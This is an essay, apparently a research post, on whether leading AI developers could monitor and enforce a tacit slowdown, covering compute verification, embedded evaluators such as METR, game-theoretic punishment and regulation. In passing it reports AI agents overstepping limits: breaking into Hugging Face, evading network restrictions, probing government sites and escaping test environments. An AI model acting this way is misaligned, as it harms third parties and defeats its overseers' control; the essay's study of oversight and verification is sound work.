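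But a data centre only sets an upper limit on what its users could do, because the same chips can train models, run experiments or answer customers' questions. A gigawatt would power about 700,000 H100s, and a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy a seventh of them for a month. The share would be smaller with newer, more efficient chips. A developer with that much capacity could start such a run without building or buying anything.

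In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Anyone following the construction would have known that Anthropic would soon be able to train much larger models, but not that most of the models it released in 2026 would use fewer than 10^26 operations, as Kaplan later disclosed.

That deal also makes Google a supplier to one of its main competitors. A cloud company can see roughly how heavily a customer uses its chips, even if it can't see what the customer is training. Google probably couldn't legitimately share that information with its own AI researchers, and developers without a cloud business have no comparable information.

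### Training runs

A large pretraining run keeps tens of thousands of chips working in step, so a site's power use rises and falls in a recognisable pattern. The electricity company may notice this, but competitors don't see the meter readings. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise even with the readings, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts at tasks, which uses the chips much as serving customers does.

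Outsiders have estimated training compute from chip supplies, prices and a model's performance, but Kaplan's disclosure showed that they usually overestimated Anthropic's. In a tacit slowdown, such overestimates would be harmful because rivals would think a developer had broken a compute cap when it had kept to it, and might start racing in response.

Rivals usually learn of a training run when the developer releases the model. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and safety testing can each take weeks or months, so the lag between the start of the run and the release could easily be half a year. A developer that never released the model could hide the run for longer.

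### Unreleased models

The best evidence on how far internal models are ahead of public ones comes from a METR exercise that began in February 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used AI and how fast they were progressing. All four confirmed that these were their best models at the time. According to URIBurner's summary of the findings, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found that none of these models was significantly more capable than the best models publicly documented by 19 May.

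METR examined the models in February and March but compared them with what the public knew in late May. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was still an internal model when METR tested it in March, but the public knew about it by May. A developer could therefore have been two or three months ahead of public models in early spring without contradicting METR's finding. The finding also doesn't cover anything developers finished after March. Companies could have withdrawn at any point without METR telling the public, so rivals could infer nothing from a company's absence from such a report.

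Later evidence covers individual companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes its models as of 15 July. The most capable was Model 2, an unreleased model that was slightly better overall than Mythos 5. On 7 August OpenAI disclosed that it was slowing work on an unreleased model, Astra, because of its hacking abilities. The public learned about both models because their developers chose to describe them.

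The known gaps have been short, but the same gap now hides more progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a figure of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of overall capability, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, withholding a model for three months would hide as much progress as Anthropic previously made in nearly six.

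### Better methods

Algorithmic improvements may matter more than anything else on the list, but they leave no physical trace, so rivals can only guess what made a model better.

METR had trouble explaining the acceleration even from inside the company. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. METR thought that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or Anthropic's models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

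Researchers who change jobs know a good deal about their former employer's methods. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had spent three years on pretraining research there and at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). But such researchers' inside knowledge stops at the day they left, and confidentiality agreements limit what they can tell a new employer.

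### How could anyone verify a training run?

To rule out a secret run, an inspector would have to know how many chips a developer has and what they have been doing. Yonadav Shavit set out an early design for this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model. It has three parts:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory (the numbers that make up the model), in a form that inspectors can retrieve later.
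2. The developer keeps enough records of each training run to prove how it produced those weights.
3. Authorities track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.

Inspectors would need to look at only a few of the snapshots. If an undeclared run occupies a fraction f of the chips, and inspectors examine k snapshots chosen at random, the chance that at least one comes from the run is

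1 − (1 − f)^k

With 20 snapshots, inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching a run that used a seventh of the chips, as in the gigawatt example. They would need about 300 snapshots to have the same chance of catching a run that used 1% of the chips. Both figures assume that nobody has tampered with the snapshots and that inspectors can tell which ones belong to a declared run.

Inspectors could check a reported training run by repeating small parts of it. The developer would save the model at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick a few intervals at random, redo the training from one saved version to the next, and see whether the results matched. Repeating one interval in a hundred would take about 1% of the original computation. The match would not be exact, because chips produce slightly different rounding errors. Inspectors would also need access to training data that developers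 guard closely. A successful check would show that the declared run took place, but it would not rule out undeclared runs.

For that, inspectors would have to account for the rest of the chips very accurately. In one month 700,000 H100s can perform about 7 × 10^26 operations. If inspectors could verify how the company had used 95% of this capacity, the other 5% would still allow 3.5 × 10^25 operations a month, enough for an undeclared run of 10^26 operations in three months.

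Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest using six largely independent layers of verification, so that a failure in one does not defeat the whole system. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development this way, but that much of the technology still has to be built and tested.

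Some of the simpler tools already exist. Developers keep logs of the jobs they run, cloud companies record usage for billing, and some AI chips can prove their identity and the software they are running to a remote computer. An auditor with access to these records could now estimate the size of a training run. Tamper-resistant snapshots and attached monitoring devices are still proposals for training on this scale.

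Both designs are meant for governments, which can demand access and punish a refusal. Nobody has that power in a tacit slowdown, so each developer would have to volunteer access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic currently treats information about compute and training as commercially sensitive. Its alternative is to show such information to outsiders and have them publish their conclusions.

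### What Anthropic lets evaluators see and publish

In September Amodei promised that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators permanent access, equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams, and the right to publish without its editorial control. In October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings, so their right to publish was weaker than Amodei's promise had suggested.

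METR's access seems substantial. For its assessment of the acceleration, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. An outside organisation has therefore already seen much of the information needed to monitor a common pace.

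Rivals have seen much less of this evidence. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason, but the redactions make tacit coordination harder because other developers are the ones who need to be convinced. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence.

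METR has also published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considers whether models with aims their developers did not intend could cause a catastrophe. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report, without employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it required no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

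The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is more relevant to pace. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven research.

A discrepancy in the August risk report shows that evaluators can correct what a developer tells the public. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. A rival that read only the public version would have thought Anthropic was moving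 more slowly than Anthropic's own staff believed it might be.

Rivals have some reason to trust what METR publishes, since it has disagreed with Anthropic in public. The delay is a bigger problem, because METR published its reviews of the 15 July models more than three months later, on 20 October and 5 November. By then a developer could have broken a 14-day waiting rule several times and benefited from the faster research for months.

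A report that covered only whether the developer had kept to its waiting period could be much quicker. An evaluator with access to usage logs could publish one every month. Anthropic's redaction rules may already allow this, since METR was free to share its broad conclusions. Requiring evaluators to announce any loss of access would also help, because rivals could then assume that an evaluator who had announced nothing still had access.

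### OpenAI's pilot and the three dismissals

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations.

| Evaluator | Assignment at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice |
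| METR | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and tests of the monitoring system |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training |

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access" (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). NPR reports that the pilot appears to give much more restricted access than Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but also thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

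None of the four assignments is about how fast OpenAI is developing its models. METR will learn a good deal about one very large training run and will see samples of the model at different stages. But its access is limited to the selected run, so it could not tell a rival whether there were other runs.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought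 in to investigate its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

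Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not given details. Either way, employees are now more likely to worry about what they may tell an evaluator. The three researchers feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI's pilot also gives the company some control over what evaluators can publish from such conversations. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. A rival could learn from a disclosed refusal that evidence was missing, but not what the evidence was.

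### What could a competitor confirm about OpenAI's pauses?

OpenAI has announced two pauses in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the first. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. At publication, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued. OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September, five days after an agent in a training environment got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI stopped training its latest models, evaluating them and running them with tools. It would not restart the training run in which the incident happened.

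A competitor could confirm very little of this for itself. ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer services kept working normally during the second pause, so they gave no sign of it. Power use would not have helped much either, because OpenAI could have switched the idle chips to smaller experiments or to serving customers, and a satellite image or even a meter reading would have looked much the same.

OpenAI's August announcement of the first pause mentioned reinforcement learning but not pretraining. Even a competitor that fully believed it would not have known how much of OpenAI's work towards its next model had stopped.

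Outside evidence of the incidents was somewhat better. Hugging Face could examine its own servers after the break-in, and OpenAI's agents also probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. But victims can miss an intrusion. When Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests, it found three in which Claude had escaped the test environment. Two affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

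OpenAI's own monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the September incident, and human reviewers saw it three minutes later. Everyone else found out five days later, when OpenAI chose to publish.

The first pause was even less useful for coordination because OpenAI disclosed the two-week stop only after it had happened. Anthropic had also stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after incidents reported in late July, and disclosed this around the start of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The two pauses probably overlapped, so two leading developers may have been holding back at the same time before either had announced it. If so, neither could have treated the other's restraint as a reason to continue its own.

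The US government knew more than competitors did about at least one slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay Astra. If several developers did this, the government could in principle tell each whether the others were holding back, but their coordination would then no longer be purely tacit.

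Some people in the industry saw the need for better evidence at the time. In August, Pachocki told reporters that it was important to start building tools for coordinating this kind of pacing across companies and countries (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

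### Could indirect evidence be enough?

AI companies are not very good at keeping secrets. The Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's dismissals before the company announced them. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki, an earlier episode that the company had kept quiet about. Hundreds of people may know about a large training run, many of them with friends at other companies. A competitor might be able to judge a developer's pace without an inspector by combining rumours with benchmark results, job moves and power use.

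Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance that a rival has abandoned a common pace. It then notices four signs, each twice as likely if the rival is racing as if it isn't. If the signs are independent, they multiply the odds by 16, and the probability rises to 64%. But one event can easily produce all four. A new training method would improve benchmark results, start rumours, attract recruits and increase demand for computing, even if the rival was keeping to the pace. If the four signs carry only as much information as two independent ones, the probability rises to just 31%. A developer that valued the slowdown would probably not abandon it on that evidence.

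Journalists and former employees are more likely to reveal a dramatic incident or a dispute than the fact that a research team started using a new model on day 9 instead of day 15. But a rival would need to know when the team started to check whether Anthropic was keeping to its waiting period.

Indirect evidence should still expose large, lasting deviations. If a developer spent six months training something far beyond its rivals' models, so many employees and suppliers would probably be involved that word would get out before release. This puts some limit on how far a secret race could go. Indirect evidence is much less likely to reveal that a developer used its models slightly too early or ran somewhat too many experiments, and these small advantages may compound as AI speeds up research.

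### Release pacing and training pacing

Developers already come close to meeting the monitoring condition for releases. Each can see when a rival releases a model, so if the understanding is that nobody releases before a certain date, a breach is obvious the same day. A fixed wait between finishing a model and releasing it is harder to monitor because the finishing date is private, but an evaluator could confirm that date without revealing anything about how the developer built the model. Compliance with limits on the abilities of released models would still be disputed, since METR already struggles to measure those abilities.

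Developers don't currently meet this condition for training. Competitors can see how much capacity a developer has to train models but not how it uses that capacity, and they learn about most training runs and internal models months later, largely from what the developer chooses to disclose. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that developers could sustain restraint despite such delays only if they thought racing was very dangerous. Better monitoring looks possible, since METR has already reviewed training-compute data inside Anthropic. But every frontier developer would have to give an evaluator that kind of access, covering all its training and internal use, and let the evaluator report quickly on whether the developer was keeping to the pace. Anthropic has come closest so far, but METR's published reviews there have appeared more than three months after the models.

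## What could the others do to a developer that broke ranks?

A punishment has to start before a developer has finished profiting from its deviation, cost it more than it gained, and be worthwhile for the developers that impose it. The possible punishments in *Airtours* would have come too late, hurt the deviating operator too little, or cost the other operators too much.

If one AI developer broke ranks, the others could return to racing, the counterpart of a price war. Any frontier developer could do this without an agreement. But racing takes time, may increase the danger to the developer that does it, and may not undo what the deviator has gained.

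### How fast could the others respond?

A developer that has been holding back often has capabilities it isn't fully using. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic postponed releases and also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. It could lift such a limit in a day and release a finished model within days or weeks.

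Starting a new pretraining run is a slower way to respond, because it takes months to produce anything a developer can sell or use. The other developers also can't respond until they learn of the deviation, which could take months more if it is a hidden training run.

The quick responses would undo precautions that the retaliating developer took for good reasons. To retaliate by ending its pause in general releases, Anthropic would have to release a model it thought lacked adequate protection against misuse. Johnson writes that Amodei also suggested Anthropic would not stand alone and watch competitors pass it. Rivals can take this as a warning, but they can't tell from it what Anthropic would do or when.

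Anthropic could respond more mildly by changing the length of its 14-day wait before reusing a new model for research. The Straits Times reports that Amodei said the wait could grow over time. Anthropic could lengthen it as rivals adopted their own waits and shorten it if they dropped them. Small changes would add little danger, but they would deter rivals only if the rivals knew that the length depended on their conduct.

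### Would they want to race?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out the usual account of arms races with four payoffs for each side: T if it races alone, R if both hold back, P if both race, and S if it holds back while the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs rank in that order, from highest to lowest. The essay argues that a nuclear arms race fits this pattern and that the AI race does not.

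A threat to race is credible if P is higher than S, because a developer whose rival is racing then does better by racing too. If racing back would be so dangerous that S is higher, a developer can break ranks knowing that the others won't race in response.

Suppose a developer thinks the chance of disaster is 10% if only the deviator races and 15% if the developer races too. It values a future without disaster at 100 if it keeps up, so racing is worth 0.85 × 100 = 85. Holding back is worth 0.9 times the value of a future in which it has fallen behind. Racing is better if falling behind would reduce the value of its future from 100 to below about 94, a loss of only 6%. If joining in would raise the chance of disaster from 10% to 40%, racing would be better only if falling behind reduced that value by more than a third.

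Most companies would probably expect to lose much more than 6% by falling behind, so the threat looks credible unless one more racer adds a lot of danger. A second racer adds danger only if it takes the lead in Fudenberg and Koh's models, whereas every developer's work adds some in Gan's model.

An executive who also counted the losses to people outside the company would find even five extra percentage points of risk hard to accept. The developers most worried about AI would therefore be the least credible when threatening to punish a developer that broke ranks, though they also need less deterring than the others.

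Even developers willing to punish a deviation might be tempted to forgive it. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, with a hazard of 0.7, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 times the current rate of profit and permanent racing 0.37. If two firms were still almost level after a very brief deviation, both would gain about 8% by returning to pacing. With a hazard of 0.9 they would gain 16%, so the temptation to forgive grows with the hazard. A developer that expects to be forgiven has little reason to fear punishment for breaking ranks.

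A threat to resume racing is somewhat more credible when developers don't communicate, because ending the race also takes coordination. Each developer has to believe that the others have stopped. In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, players who could chat sometimes resumed cooperating after one of them had cheated. Developers that didn't communicate would find this harder, so any mistake would do more damage.

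Firms can end a price war by raising their prices again. A race is harder to limit, because the capabilities that firms gain during it remain afterwards. In the example with a hazard of 0.7, two firms that are level would pause to let safety research catch up only if the pause lasted no more than about 0.07 units of time. Safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm's capabilities, so each unit of racing requires an equally long pause. If the firms raced for longer than that limit to punish a deviation, they would no longer want to stop.

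### When a lead outlasts the punishment

A developer that breaks ranks to train a better model keeps that model even after the others start racing, whereas a shop that cuts its prices loses its advantage once its rivals match the cut. On a related point, *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper on technology races, criticizes models based on repeated games for leaving out stocks of arms or knowledge that persist from one period to the next. It treats these stocks as essential to arms races.

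The lead may also grow, because models now help build their successors. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they had between 2021 and 2025. Progress doesn't necessarily speed up as much as code output, but a developer with a better model can probably do research faster than its rivals.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives a numerical example of this. If a developer triples its training compute in a year and makes its methods three times as efficient, scale increases ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase.

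Suppose one developer secretly moves at the doubled rate for six months while the others continue at the normal one. Its effective scale grows ninefold and theirs threefold, so it is ahead by a factor of three. If the others match its speed on the day they find out, its lead stays the same. If they need another six months to reach that speed, because they lack the model that is accelerating the deviator's research, the lead grows to a factor of nine.

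The profits from the earlier repeated game show how this affects deterrence. Each developer earns 10 a month while all hold back, 16 while it alone races, and 4 while everyone races. With a monthly discount factor of 0.97 and a six-month detection lag, in present value the deviator gains about 33 before the others find out, and an ordinary return to racing then costs it 167. Now suppose the deviator also has a lead that adds 4 a month to its profit when the punishment begins.

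| What happens to the lead | Net cost of the punishment to the deviator | Does deviating pay? |
|---|---|---|
| It vanishes at once, like the advantage from a price cut | 167 | No |
| It halves every six months | 142 | No |
| It stays the same | 56 | No |
| It doubles over two years, then stays the same | −19 | Yes |

In the last case, the deviator eventually earns 12 a month while everyone is racing, compared with 10 when everyone held back, so it is better off even after being punished and without counting what it gained in the first six months. More patience wouldn't deter it, because a patient developer gives more weight to the years in which it earns more from its lead.

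The calculation leaves out the risk of disaster, which would make deviating less attractive. Leads in AI have been short so far, so a lead that halves every six months may be closer to recent experience than one that doubles. But if AI takes over more of the research, leads could last longer. The threat of a return to racing would then deter developers less, just as racing became more dangerous.

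### Do safety frameworks threaten retaliation?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a policy on severe risks that takes account of what rivals do. A developer considering breaking ranks could read these policies for signs of how the others would respond.

In April 2025 OpenAI added its clause, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The clause drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote that its Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause, "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.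 By August the company was rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face breach, according to Constantin (2026).

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) says that Google DeepMind may consider what is already available when it decides whether to release a model that people could misuse to cause severe harm. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The company can also accept security that matches what others apply to similar models. For models that could automate AI research, Google keeps the comparison with others for security but does not list it among the considerations for deployment safeguards. The deployment requirements do not apply to further development in either case, so they do little to limit the pace of training, whatever rivals do.

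Anthropic has moved furthest from an unconditional promise. Its first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a set of plans for itself and a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The current version, 3.4, took effect in July and has three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them apply to models that can replace its researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress:

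- *Anthropic has a clear lead.* It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- *Competitors are careful.* If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can.

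Anthropic's remaining commitment is to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is significantly better than its own and that it could copy at a similar cost. Anthropic will not necessarily delay anything, though it also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models if another company releases one first.

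OpenAI's and Google's clauses are more excuses for deviation than threats of retaliation. Both companies explain why relaxing their safeguards would do little additional harm once a rival had been careless. Neither promises to make the rival's release unprofitable, and OpenAI's conditions would slow its response. The clauses may still deter deviation slightly, because a developer that dropped its safeguards to save money would know that others might do the same. The savings could be considerable, since Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%.

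Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is closer to the strategies in a repeated game, since rivals can secure its restraint by being careful themselves. But the promise requires strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is being careful, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. A single secretive rival could therefore release it from the commitment. In a stable tacit slowdown, a developer would instead keep to the common pace until it had good evidence that another developer had broken it.

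Under Anthropic's commitment for when it is in the lead, the delay can end once a competitor catches up. A rival that ignores the slowdown therefore loses nothing, and by catching up it frees Anthropic to speed up again. This protects Anthropic from falling behind, but the rival's only punishment is that the race resumes.

### Chips, money, customers and staff

Developers might prefer a punishment that didn't require them to build anything more dangerous. Most of the possible levers belong to somebody else.

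| Lever | Who controls it | Would using it take an agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip designers such as Nvidia and Google, and the factories that make the chips | Yes, unless the deviator depended on one supplier |
| Cloud capacity | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and smaller providers | One provider could refuse alone, but a complete cut-off would take several |
| Capital | Shareholders, lenders and large technology companies | Each can refuse alone, but only many together could starve a large developer |
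| Customers | Businesses, governments and individual users | No, but enough of them would have to leave |
| Staff | Researchers and engineers | No |
| Reputation | Journalists, evaluators, employees and rival executives | No |

Google could decide on its own not to sell Anthropic more chip capacity, but it would lose the sales, and existing contracts would limit how soon it could act. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether Google was enforcing a common pace or just weakening a competitor. And if Google broke ranks, Anthropic would have no comparable way to put pressure on it. Nvidia can put pressure on more developers, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the September call to slow down.

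If several suppliers jointly refused to serve a developer, that would be a boycott. It would require an explicit agreement, which would expose them to antitrust action.

Investors can act separately, but to punish the developer they would have to turn down a company whose products had just improved. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day Amodei announced the 14-day wait, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors don't punish restraint, and tolerating restraint in one company wouldn't show that they would withdraw money from a faster one.

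Customers usually want the best model they can get, so they are more likely to reward a deviation than to punish it. A serious accident could change this, but customers would have little reason to leave a developer just for starting a training run early.

Staff are a more promising source of pressure. They decide individually where to work, and the deviator's own researchers would know about a secret training run long before its rivals did. If enough of them left, or if candidates turned the company down, its research would slow. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies partly on recruits. He writes that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that a leading company can pull others along "with more force". But a developer that has just moved ahead also appeals to ambitious researchers.

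Developers control their own prices, so they could respond to a deviation by selling their existing models more cheaply. This would reduce the deviator's revenue without requiring a more capable model. Serving the additional customers would also use computing power that could otherwise go into research. But lower prices would hurt every competitor, including those that had kept to the pace, and a company that depends on model sales would suffer more than one with other large businesses. Google could therefore keep prices low for longer than Anthropic. A price cut might also have little effect on a deviator whose model was so much better that customers would pay extra for it.

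### Could the government do the punishing?

A government can stop a developer directly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two latest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order showed how much a single decision in Washington could affect a developer's business, though it was not a punishment for going too fast.

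Amodei's legislative outline of November 2026 would use such power to regulate the pace of AI development. According to Johnson, the government could either limit the computing power that companies use for AI research and development or block the training and deployment of new models until suitable safeguards exist. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second option because it gives companies a reason to develop better safeguards. He suggests that a new law could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is warranted.

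In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts that Dario Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new rules. Both men think liability is insufficient by itself. It would not punish a developer for breaking a common pace if the developer harmed nobody who could sue.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October would give the government much less power. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety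 Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. A judge in Washington would then decide whether to halt the model (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). Safety advocates complained that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

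The government could hardly ever meet this court test against a developer that moved faster than the common pace. Suppose a company promised to wait 14 days before using a new model for research but began on day three. The government couldn't show that this put 50 people in imminent danger. The same would probably be true of each further early start, even if together they made the race much more dangerous.

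Threats between states are another possibility. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the projects of any state that tried.

If a government enforced the pace, its enforcement would replace tacit coordination. A developer would hold back because a regulator could stop it, even if its rivals would never notice a breach or would prefer not to punish one. Regulation also avoids the main weaknesses of racing as a punishment, because a regulator can halt a training run before the developer's lead becomes permanent and doesn't have to build a dangerous model to do so.

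A law that only required disclosure could support tacit coordination, because it would help developers see what their rivals were doing but leave them to decide how to respond. Amodei's proposals for embedded evaluators and risk assessments could give rivals better information, while his proposals for a waiting period and a power to block training would make retaliation by rivals largely unnecessary.

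The prospect of a law could already affect the developers' behaviour. Johnson notes that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority if his party won a majority, which it did in November. A developer that expects a speed limit within a year may hold back now to influence the limit's terms or to earn goodwill. Or it may hurry to finish its largest training run before the limit applies, which would leave its rivals little time to punish it.

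## Could outsiders undo the restraint?

Even if the leading developers could monitor one another's training runs and had good reason to keep to the slowdown, their restraint would fail if another developer built the models they were holding back. In *Airtours*, the judges thought hundreds of small operators might together supply the holidays that three large ones withheld. AI has far fewer outsiders, but some are only a few months behind the leaders.

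### Who would be in the group?

The most likely members of a tacit slowdown are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose heads all supported the September call. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, counts only four substantive providers of closed models, meaning models that customers can use only through a service the developer controls. SpaceX is the least certain member because it has endorsed a slowdown without announcing any limit on itself. It also owns the world's largest AI data centre, so if it carried on at full speed, the other three would face a very well-equipped outsider.

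Several other developers train models near the frontier. In China, Moonshot and DeepSeek release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Alibaba kept the weights of its new Qwen4-Max private and claimed that the model rivals OpenAI's and Anthropic's, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). The Paris company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in October, and Amazon released those of Ergo on 1 December.

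Meta is a borderline case. Like three of the likely members, it gave METR access to its best internal models in February, but it has not been among the companies taking up the September call. Its new model, Muse Wonder, ranks below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on one widely used index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

### How far behind are the followers?

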